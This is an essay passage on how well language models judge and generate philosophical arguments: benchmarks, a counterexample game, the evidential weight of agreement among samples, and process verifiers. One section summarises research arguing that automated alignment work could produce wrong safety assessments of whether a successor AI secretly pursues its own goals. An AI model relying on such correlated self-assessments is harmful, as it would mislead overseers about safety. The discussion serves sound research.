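Letting a model reason at length considerably improves its answers in mathematics. Cooper and colleagues tested whether the same holds for judging philosophical arguments. They compared ten pairs of judges. In each pair, one judge was a model with extended reasoning, and the other was the same model, or a closely related one, without it.

Extended reasoning lowered the loss in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Nearly all the differences are small compared with their uncertainty.

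The judges without extended reasoning still explained their scores step by step, as Claude Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia, so the result shows only that longer reasoning added little to a short written analysis in these models. Cooper and colleagues believe that thinking for longer can help. Their best guess about why it added little here is that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to questions without an answer key. The models in these pairs are from 2025 or earlier, and training may have changed since.

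### Where newer models stand

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe a larger version of the dataset, under the name LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so the scores still depend heavily on one person. The index combines LMCA with two other tests:

| Test | What it measures | Weight | Estimated best possible score |
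|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | How well a model's ratings of arguments match the human ones | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 20% | 100 |

In ACCoRD, for example, one instance of a model might estimate the probability of a claim A, and another the probability that A and B are both true. If the second estimate is higher than the first, the two are inconsistent, so we know at least one is wrong even without knowing the right answer.

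Noise in the human ratings limits the best possible LMCA score to 85, so the highest possible score on the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August 2026, at 73.6. ACCoRD and DTBench can contribute at most 40 points to the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

Models score highest on questions that have right answers. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD were still well below their ceilings. But the index has risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027.

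A high LMCA score wouldn't prove that a model is strict enough. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average human ones, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If humans score three critiques 0, 0.5 and 1, and a model scores them 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the correlation is perfect even though the model gave a worthless critique half marks. Such leniency is a problem for a user deciding whether a single criticism is sound, but not for one picking the best of several.

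To test whether models can write good criticism, Cooper and colleagues propose having one model write a new critique of a position and another rate it, after showing the rater several critiques of that position with their human scores. They describe these ratings as fairly accurate but don't yet include them in the index. In the earlier dataset, a model would occasionally make a correct point and then add an explanation or example that showed it hadn't understood the point. The raters disagreed about how much credit to give in these cases, and any test of this kind may face the same difficulty.

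### The Counterexample Game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested models on writing counterexamples, one of the oldest forms of philosophical argument. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus proposes that justice means paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lends someone a weapon, goes mad and then wants it back. Returning it would pay the debt but wouldn't be just, so the definition fails. Philosophers call such a definition a conceptual analysis. Its conditions are meant to cover every instance of a concept and nothing else, so a single counterexample refutes it.

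Drucker and Mahowald chose 20 concepts, including friend, game, expert, to lie and to forgive. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for friend. One model instance then wrote a counterexample, another revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. The revising instances were told not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

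In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles in six ten-round runs per concept, producing 1,200 counterexamples. A second experiment ran for 50 rounds and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, chosen at random for each step. Opus 4.5 also judged whether each counterexample was valid, meaning that the definition misclassifies the case.

#### How strict is the judge?

To check Opus's judgments, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 of the counterexamples Opus had written. They accepted 32% as valid on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

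When Opus and the human raters disagreed, it was nearly always because Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. Five people and Opus each judged 60 counterexamples, giving 300 pairs of human and model verdicts. The verdicts differed in 108 pairs, and in 96 of those Opus was the one that accepted. Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that a human rater accepted, but also 47% of those that a human rater rejected. As a filter, it would lose few good objections but let through nearly half of the bad ones.

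The human raters also often disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57 to 78% of the counterexamples, but two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree 56% of the time. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of human raters and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. Opus therefore tended to favour the same counterexamples as the humans but judged them more leniently. A correlation like the LMCA score can't detect that kind of leniency.

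The raters here probably agreed less than Cooper's did partly because their task was different. Cooper's raters followed detailed rules, and the critiques they rated ranged from worthless to excellent. The raters here had to decide whether an ordinary word applies to an unusual case, and competent speakers can disagree about that. For example, under one definition, to accuse someone is to say that they did something wrong. The counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the definition handled the case correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

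Other cases were clear. Opus challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the evening. Everyone accepted this counterexample, since poker is still a game. Opus also challenged a definition of a neighbour that required close proximity, describing a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. All the human raters and Opus as judge rejected this counterexample because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

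Another counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, arguing that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all classify make-believe as a game. Ordinary usage is relevant to what a word means, but citing psychologists and game theorists is an appeal to authority, which would get no credit under Cooper and colleagues' rules. Drucker and Mahowald noticed that Opus sometimes appealed to outside authority like this, while the people more often gave a short intuitive verdict and said when they were unsure.

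#### More rounds, longer definitions

The counterexamples got worse as the game went on. In the chains that Opus wrote alone, it judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, 42 to 50% of those in the second and third rounds, and 17 to 30% from the sixth round on. In the mixed chains, the share judged valid fell from 48% in the first round to 9% in the last. Since Opus is a lenient judge, human raters would probably have accepted fewer.

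Some decline is expected, because a better definition leaves fewer faults to find. But by Opus's ratings, the definitions in the mixed chains stopped becoming more accurate after about two rounds. They kept growing, from an average of 11 words to 95, and turned into lists of special cases despite the instruction not to list exceptions.

The procedure explains part of this. Every round calls for a counterexample, whether or not a good one exists, and the next instance has to revise the definition in response. If the counterexample is invalid, the revision fixes a fault that wasn't there. Song's repeated reviews also produced many false alarms, but in the Counterexample Game they also change the text. One requirement in the definition of an expert, understanding principles rather than merely knowing facts, appeared or disappeared about four times per chain. Letting the critic report that it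 found nothing, and checking each counterexample before the revision, might prevent some of these unnecessary revisions. Given how much Opus accepted, the checker should probably be a person or a model with a much stricter prompt.

Some concepts were easier to attack than others. Opus judged 55% of the counterexamples valid for "neighbour" and 52% for "forgiving", but only 12% for "mistake" and 15% for "cheating". Separate chains for the same concept mostly had similar rates, so if a concept yielded few valid counterexamples, running the game again from the same definition is unlikely to yield many more.

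#### With and without the earlier rounds

Drucker and Mahowald showed each instance the full history of counterexamples and revisions in half of the chains, and only the current definition in the other half, much as a fresh-context critic sees only a finished text. The shares of valid counterexamples were almost identical, at 35.0% with the history and 36.0% without it in the Opus chains, and 16.7% and 18.0% in the mixed ones.

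So including the history made little difference to how often a counterexample was valid. This agrees with Farrag's software experiment, where reviewers with and without the earlier conversation found visible errors almost equally often. The result also counts against trying to fix the decline over the rounds by showing the models the objections earlier instances had raised. If the models had been failing mainly because they couldn't see those objections, the history should have helped.

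The result is weaker evidence about whether a philosopher should open a new session to criticise a text. In the game Drucker and Mahowald describe, one instance writes each counterexample and another revises the definition. In the chains with history, the critic sees a record of other instances' work, but it has not itself defended the definition in a long conversation. In the chains without history, earlier revisions still affect the critic because they shaped the current definition. If an early counterexample sent the definition in a bad direction, the critic still starts from there.

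The measure could also miss a real difference. With 600 counterexamples in each half of the Opus experiment, chance could hide a gap of about five percentage points in either direction, and somewhat more if counterexamples from the same chain tend to succeed or fail together. Validity also doesn't show whether a counterexample is new. A critic without the history might repeat a valid objection whenever a revision brings the old fault back, while a critic with the history might find different ones, and both would get the same score. The verdicts come from Opus 4.5, which also wrote the counterexamples in the main experiment. All 60 counterexamples that people rated came from chains without the history, so nobody has checked whether people would see a difference between the two conditions.

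## What does agreement among samples show about a philosophical conclusion?

There is no reference answer for whether the man with the ashes did wrong. If 95 of 100 samples conclude that he did not, whether their agreement should make anyone more confident in that verdict depends on why they agree.

### Why a majority proves less here

Taking the majority answer among samples helps only if the model tends toward the right answer, and nobody can check whether it does on a question like whether we must keep promises to the dead. A good record on questions with known answers doesn't show that it does, because the model may be biased on exactly this kind of question.

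The agreement may still deserve some weight. Models learn from text that includes a great deal of expert argument. If good arguments persuade more careful writers than bad ones do, the answer a model favors gives some information about which arguments are good. The blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* takes this view of a puzzle in decision theory. It treats agreement among the models it tested as some evidence for their answer, but asks whether they would still agree if the wording changed.

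The opposing view is that samples show only which conclusion the model favors. The model may favor it because the arguments for it are good, because people post that opinion most often online, or because human raters rewarded it during training. Taking more samples doesn't show which of these is the cause, because every sample reflects the same tendency.

Both views can be right. The lean may be weak evidence, but 100 samples of it are worth little more than one report.

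### Four reports or one

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that report if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the conclusion is false. If someone starts at even odds, one report with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Four independent reports with that ratio raise the odds to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or almost 99%. Four copies of one report leave the odds at 3 to 1, because each copy was certain to match the original whether or not the conclusion is true. Anyone who mistakes the copies for independent reports will put the risk of error at about 1% when it is 25%.

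Samples from one language model usually fall between these extremes. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier study such cases with a model adapted from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In it, a source reports whether some testable consequence of a hypothesis holds, and a reliable source reports correctly. Bovens and Hartmann assume that an unreliable source answers at random, so two reports from it can easily differ. Claveau and Grenier find this strange and instead give an unreliable source a fixed bias toward yes or no. This fixed bias resembles the bias that a language model's samples share, which resampling leaves in place, while the random answers resemble the language model's random slips.

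Their formulas measure how strongly two positive reports support the hypothesis. Suppose the consequence holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Suppose also that the source has a 60% chance of being reliable and that an unreliable source has a 45% chance of being biased toward yes. One positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| What the two reports have in common | Combined likelihood ratio |
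|---|---|
| Same source, same consequence | 3.0 |
| Same source, different consequences | 3.6 |
| Different sources, same consequence | 6.1 |
| Different sources, different consequences | 9.0 |

With these numbers, asking a new source adds much more than asking the old source a new question. Asking the same model for a second argument is roughly like the second row. Asking another company's model goes only part of the way toward the lower rows, because such models still share many errors.

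More varied evidence can even give a hypothesis less support. Suppose each consequence of a hypothesis holds 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. The source has an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source is equally likely to always report yes or always report no. One positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, but positive reports from the same source on two different consequences have a combined ratio of only 1.16. A reliable source would rarely confirm both consequences, while a source biased toward yes always would, so the second confirmation is mainly a sign of bias. Similarly, a model that finds one new argument after another for the conclusion it already favours may be showing bias.

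What the reports agree on also matters. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss reports that are too odd not to be true. When several independent witnesses give the same implausible report, it can deserve more confidence than a plausible one would, because witnesses who were making things up would be unlikely to invent the same odd story. A shared verdict of "no wrong" isn't very odd, since there are only a few possible verdicts. An unusual argument that appears in several samples is more striking, but the samples aren't independent witnesses, and the model may have learned the argument from a single book.

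### When two derivations count as separate support

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) recommends that fallible thinkers look for robust results. Any step of a derivation can go wrong, so long derivations often fail. But if three independent derivations each have a 40% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is only 6.4%. Wimsatt opens with Charles Peirce's remark that philosophical reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain.

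The calculation requires independent derivations, and Wimsatt describes a case where scientists only appeared to have them. Biologists had long argued about group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Researchers on both sides of the debate had built twelve mathematical models, and almost all of these implied that group selection rarely matters. Then Michael Wade ran experiments with flour beetles in which group selection often overpowered selection among individuals. Wade then examined the models and found five common assumptions, all unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five contained them all. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they reproduce.

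The twelve results were therefore much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones, even though the people who produced them disagreed with each other. The beetle experiment gave Wade a reason to look for the assumptions they shared. Nobody can run such an experiment on promises to the dead, so a philosopher has to look for shared assumptions without an experimental result to prompt the search.

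Two derivations need more than different premises for their agreement to support a conclusion. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that evidence can rest on different materials, assumptions or theories and still lack the independence that a robustness argument needs. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes a more practical test: a further result adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from one plant's pollen moving about in water. The unusual shape of those grains might have caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. A life force might have caused it, but powdered minerals also moved. The experiments were nearly identical, but each new one ruled out a rival explanation under which the motion should have stopped.

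The same test works for the 95 samples about the ashes. Resampling rules out a random slip as the explanation for their agreement. The phrase "nobody ever found out" may make the act seem harmless, which a user can test by deleting it. The model may also reach its verdict only by assuming that breaking a promise is wrong only if it causes harm, which the user can test by asking for a judgment that doesn't rely on that assumption. If the verdict changes, all 95 samples depended on that one premise. The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model has absorbed a popular opinion, because other models were probably trained on much of the same text and could share that opinion.

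### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how unanimity among samples can look impressive but be hard to interpret. A person can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected them to take both.

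*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes Nozick's paradox as two seemingly valid lines of reasoning with opposite conclusions. A person who takes both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty, so it seems better to take only that one. But the predictor has already acted, so taking both gives $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) connects the argument for one box with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it indicates about the outcome, and the argument for two with causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, but a causal decision theorist denies that this comparison is relevant.

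According to Epoch AI, 407 of the 537 questions in the decision theory benchmark DTBench have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. Researchers can measure whether voting helps with questions like these, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether one should take one box, and don't count toward the score. A vote on those questions only shows which attitude is most common among the samples.

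An informal test from early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, put Newcomb's problem to seven models from seven companies, and all of them took one box. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 31% of philosophers favoured one box and about 39% favoured two. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% favoured two. The models' unanimity therefore doesn't simply reflect expert opinion.

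The post lists several possible explanations for the agreement. The training text may favour one-boxing, perhaps because of the online communities that discuss the problem most. Human raters may have preferred answers that sound cooperative. Or one-boxing may be right, and the models may have reached that answer by sound reasoning. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the first two influences would make all seven models choose one box even if two-boxing were right. Their unanimity then favours one-boxing by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, however many times each model is sampled.

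The post also mentions a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that models which do better on decision theory questions that have correct answers are more likely to take one box. Better reasoning could lead to one-boxing, but human specialists lean toward taking two boxes, and more capable models may also have learned more from the same online discussions.

Changing the problem was more informative than asking again. A variant of the test cut the prize from $1 million to $1,001. Someone unsure which theory is right has a good reason to take one box when the prize is $1 million, because the possible gain is far larger than the $1,000 they might give up. The smaller prize removes that reason. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and Gemini became much less confident. Grok and DeepSeek both calculated an average of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two, but Grok still took one. The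 original agreement therefore hid a difference in how the models reached their answers. Because the test recorded only a few answers per model, it shows that such differences exist but can't show how common they are.

If every sample must answer "one box" or "two boxes", a vote among them also leaves out objections to the question itself. *When to take one box, when to take two* ends with such an objection. It challenges those who think Newcomb's problem refutes evidential approaches to describe in full a case that meets the problem's conditions, and to explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it requires.

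### How wording and order change moral verdicts

Experiments on moral questions show that a model can give the same verdict every time it runs one prompt, yet give a different verdict when the prompt changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. The table shows how often a model's verdicts differed across three runs of the same prompt, and how often its verdict changed when the prompt did.

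| Model | Nothing changed | Trivial edits | Story retold from another point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to the system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when nothing changed, with only 4% of its verdicts differing, but it changed 39% of them when the same instructions moved from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions. The last two columns rest on 100 posts per model, so each figure could be off by almost ten percentage points, but that gap is far too large to be chance. Some sensitivity to the point of view may be reasonable, since how people tell their own story can reveal something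 about them, but the position of the instructions has no bearing on who is at fault.

In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him, so a panel of these models would have changed its verdict too. Longer reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when only the set-up of the task changed.

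The order of the options has a similar effect. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, such as an act of disloyalty and an act that hurts someone. They then tried to derive a ranking of moral principles from many such choices. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the points at which no consistent ranking was possible, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as worst in one order and second least bad in the other. The models answered without reasoning first, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

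When Wasson and colleagues averaged the choices over all sets and both orders, four of the five models had nearly identical rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Averaging over both orders cancels a preference for whichever option comes first, so the result may reflect a real but weak leaning. But for three of these models, the averaged ranking matched none of their rankings on individual sets. A vote over many wordings can likewise produce a stable verdict that depends heavily on the choice of wordings.

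*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that unrelated negative text placed before a dilemma generally made models less likely to choose the prosocial option, while unrelated positive text made them more likely to.

Professional philosophers have the same weakness. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of moral scenarios influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced two comparison groups. In one pair, a person can save several people either by pushing a man to his death or by flipping a switch that causes one death. Philosophers who read about pushing first tended to condemn both acts, while those who read about the switch first tended to accept flipping it but still condemned pushing. The order also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments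 Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a forced delay and encouraged participants to consider other versions of the scenario, but the effects didn't shrink.

These results make it harder to use expert opinion as a substitute for an answer key, but a group of philosophers still differs from a set of samples. Philosophers learn about a problem from different books and teachers, so they meet the cases in different orders. A hundred samples from one prompt are all given the cases in the same order, so any effect of that order shifts them all in the same direction.

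### When are two arguments the same?

Counting arguments instead of verdicts might seem to solve the problem, but a program that can compare numbers can't easily tell whether two pages of prose make the same argument. Consider three attempts at the ashes case:

- A broken promise is wrong only if it hurts someone, and the dead feel nothing.
- Missing a lunch appointment is wrong because it wastes someone's time, and the man wasted none of his dead friend's time.
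- A duty has to be owed to somebody, and after the friend's death there was nobody to owe it to.

All three conclude that the man did no wrong. Sorting them by conclusion gives one group, and sorting them by wording gives three.

Wimsatt's account of how errors spread suggests a better criterion. A false assumption in a theory undermines everything that depends on it, but not results with independent support. Two arguments therefore give separate support to the extent that an objection can defeat one without defeating the other. The objection that a broken promise can be wrong without harming anyone undermines the arguments about feelings and lunch, but not the one about duty. The objection that people keep some claims on us after they die undermines the arguments about feelings and duty, but doesn't directly address the lunch comparison. The first objection groups the argument about feelings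 with the one about lunch, and the second groups it with the one about duty, so no single way of sorting the three is correct.

It is more useful to list the main objections and note which samples each one would defeat. If one objection applies to 90 of 100 samples, all 90 fail when that objection is sound, however different they look. The list may miss some objections, because a person or model that takes an assumption for granted may not list an objection to it.

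Even sorting free text by verdict is difficult. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models respond without any instructions, and two people then sorted 100 of the responses into the five verdicts. The two sorters agreed on 66% of the responses (Cohen's κ = 0.57), and on 89% for the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault. The sample was chosen to include many ambiguous responses, which lowered agreement, but sorting whole arguments requires finer distinctions than sorting verdicts.

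### What resampling is still good for

Disagreement among samples is more informative than agreement. van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the spread of verdicts with normalized entropy:

spread = −(1 / log *K*) · Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

*K* is the number of possible verdicts, five in this case, and pₖ is the share of samples that gave verdict *k*. The spread is 0 if all samples agree and 1 if they divide evenly among the five verdicts. Fifteen samples that split 12 to 3 have a spread of 0.31.

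Verdicts with a wider spread across runs were more likely to change when the story did. To test this fairly, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated the spread from 14 runs and counted changes relative to a separate run. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. At a spread of about 0.05, a verdict had a 15 to 25% chance of changing, depending on the model, and at 0.4 the chance was 35 to 55%. So if a dozen samples disagree, the user has learned with little effort that the verdict is fragile. If they all agree, the user still needs to reword the case, reverse the order of any options and change details that shouldn't matter.

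Resampling can also collect objections. An objection doesn't need to appear in most samples to matter, because one sound objection can refute an argument even if it appears in only one of 50. An objection that the model raises 10% of the time has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples, but one that it raises 1% of the time has only an 18% chance. Finding rare objections therefore takes many samples or, as in Hou and Tang's puzzles, a rewritten question. In the ashes example, a user might ask what the friend's family would say, or what would change if the promise had been made to a living person.

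Frequency is a bad way to rank sampled objections. The most frequent one may just be the most familiar, and a user who reads only the top three loses the main benefit of sampling widely. Someone still has to judge each objection on its merits. Since models accept many bad counterexamples, a careful reader will reject many of the objections in a model's long list.

### Research that nobody can easily check

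Researchers can also make the mistake of counting dependent results as independent. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI systems do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of the systems tries to deceive anyone. Much of this research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one.

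Suppose an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers are independent, they are strong evidence together. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and then the risk is much higher than it looks. If each paper has a likelihood ratio of 2, ten independent papers have a combined ratio of 1,024. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten papers would then be reassuring whether or not the successor is safe, the combined ratio can't exceed 10, even with another hundred papers based on the same theory.

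The overall assessment could be wrong even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the papers' results can depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this dependence to weights and training data shared by the AI systems, biases shared by the human reviewers, and methods and concepts shared across the research. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal it, since three results can be independent in every pair while any two of them determine the third. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the dependence easier to analyse, but if an AI system picks the papers, the assessment depends on that selection.

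In physics, later experiments often expose a mistake of this kind, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiments, but it proposes several tests. One is to give models research problems that people solved after the models' training cutoff. These problems require difficult judgment but have known outcomes, so researchers could also use them to measure how often unanimous samples are wrong.

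## Can a philosophical argument be checked step by step?

Since agreement among samples is weak evidence for a philosophical conclusion, a user might check the argument itself step by step. This works for some questions, such as whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But philosophers often disagree about which step is wrong, and an argument can fail even when every step looks acceptable.

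### Philosophy questions with an answer key

The closest experiments use multiple-choice questions. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took questions from the 14 fields of MMLU-Pro, which include philosophy, and had a small Llama model write 16 chains for each. A process reward model scored every step, and each chain's vote for its answer was weighted by its lowest step score. The table compares a plain vote with votes weighted by three such models. Two were trained only on mathematics, one on the Math-Shepherd data and the other, a Qwen model, on the human labels in PRM800K. The third, VersaPRM, was trained further on all 14 fields.

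| Field | Plain vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen verifier | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 64.1% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Law | 35.9% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| History | 49.2% | 49.9% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 49.1% |

The Qwen verifier added 4.8 points in mathematics but only 0.3 in philosophy, about half a question out of 149. VersaPRM added 4.3 points in philosophy, or about six questions. This gain could partly be chance, but VersaPRM beat the plain vote in all 14 fields. Variety in the training data seems to help. A verifier trained on a random selection from all fields did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics alone, even in mathematics.

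Zeng and colleagues labelled the steps in 84,098 training chains by having a larger Llama model look for the first bad step in each. The model's prompt defined good and bad steps and included the reference answer. The researchers then judged 90 of the chains themselves. They agreed with the labeller on 83% of the 30 chains it had passed and 70% of the 60 it had faulted. When they removed both the definitions and the reference answer from the prompt, agreement fell to 7% and 62%, so the labeller must have rejected nearly all the chains that the researchers considered sound.

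Because both changes were made at once, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the missing answer. The labeller was also a 2024 model without long reasoning, and strong reasoning models can find the first error in a mathematical solution without seeing the answer. But an open philosophical question has no reference answer to put in the prompt. The definitions wouldn't suit it either, because they class a step as bad if it takes a lot of effort to verify, which would rule out many premises that philosophers take seriously. Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems because they need an answer key, but this mostly limits them to questions such as what Kant held, rather than whether he was right.

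### Grading the whole solution

A verifier can also give one verdict on a whole solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared both approaches on the same 14 fields, using Zeng and colleagues' training data. They trained four verifiers from the same base model, two to judge steps and two to judge whole solutions. In each pair, one verifier wrote out its reasoning and the other only gave scores. Each verifier then picked the best of 16 chains.

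| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy over all fields |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 57.2% |
| Step verifier, with written reasoning | 64.3% |
| Whole-solution verifier, scores only | 65.4% |
| Step verifier, scores only | 65.6% |
| Whole-solution verifier, with written reasoning | 70.0% |
| Perfect selection | 86.1% |

Only the whole-solution verifier that wrote out its reasoning had a clear lead. The two verifiers that only gave scores performed equally well, although one scored individual steps and the other scored whole solutions.

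Lee and colleagues think step verifiers do badly partly because they learn to treat everything after the first error as wrong, even when the chain later corrects it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Step verifiers were especially bad at judging these solutions, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. Whole-solution verifiers did better. They seem to have used the earlier steps as well as the final answer, since their performance dropped when Lee and colleagues replaced those steps with steps from other chains.

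This test covers only mathematics, and it counts every right answer after a wrong step as a recovery. Some of these chains probably reached the answer by luck, or through two errors that cancelled out. A philosopher would want a verifier to reject them, because a true conclusion doesn't make a bad argument good. But a verifier shouldn't reject an argument over a bad premise that was later replaced. To avoid this, a user can first have a model write out the final argument without the abandoned steps, and then check that version.

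Length is the other difficulty. The probability that a chain of *T* steps is entirely right is

P(all right) = u₁ · u₂ · … · u_T

where uₜ is the probability that step *t* is right if all the earlier steps are. A verifier has to estimate every factor, and the errors in its estimates add up. Lee and colleagues prove that, if errors in distant steps are unrelated, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the product grows at least in proportion to *T*. For whole-solution verifiers, they assume that the error has a limit that doesn't depend on length, so the proof can't show that these cope better with long chains.

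In the experiments, both step verifiers lost accuracy relative to the whole-solution verifiers as chains got longer. The step verifier with written reasoning also improved less over the plain vote in fields with longer chains (a correlation of −0.61). With only 14 fields to compare, the correlations for the other three verifiers were weak enough to be due to chance.

### Five plausible premises

The same multiplication is a problem when a person checks an argument. Suppose the conclusion follows from five premises, and a careful reader gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. But no premise looks wrong, and the lowest step score is 90%, the same as for an argument with only one such premise.

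Without independence, the individual figures only set limits:

1 − Σᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ smallest pᵢ

If five premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is between 50% and 90%. It is 90% if the premises are either all true or all false, for example because they all rest on one theory. It is 50% if no two of them can be false at once, because their separate 10% risks then add up to 50%. A verifier that outputs only a score for each premise can't distinguish these cases.

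The solution is to ask how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true, for example how likely premise 4 is if premises 1 to 3 are true. Multiplying the answers gives the correct result whether or not the premises are independent, because the answers are the factors uₜ in the formula above. If all five premises rest on one theory, the first might get 90% and the others close to 100%.

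The conclusion may be true for another reason even if a premise is false, so a 59% chance that all the premises are true doesn't imply a 41% chance that the conclusion is false. If the conclusion has an even chance of being true when a premise fails, its overall probability is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80%. The product also depends on how finely someone divides the argument. A critic who splits each premise in two and gives each half 90% lowers the product to 35% without finding any error.

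### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) presents an argument that compares three imaginary populations. Nearly all of its steps seem right, but many people reject its conclusion. The figures in the table come from Pomona College (2021) course notes on ethical theory. A quality of life above zero means the life is worth living.

| Population | People | Quality of life | Total | Average |
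|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 and another 100 | 1.0 and 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. A+ is not worse than A. It adds people whose lives are worth living and takes nothing from anyone else.
2. B is better than A+. It has a higher total, a higher average and more equality.
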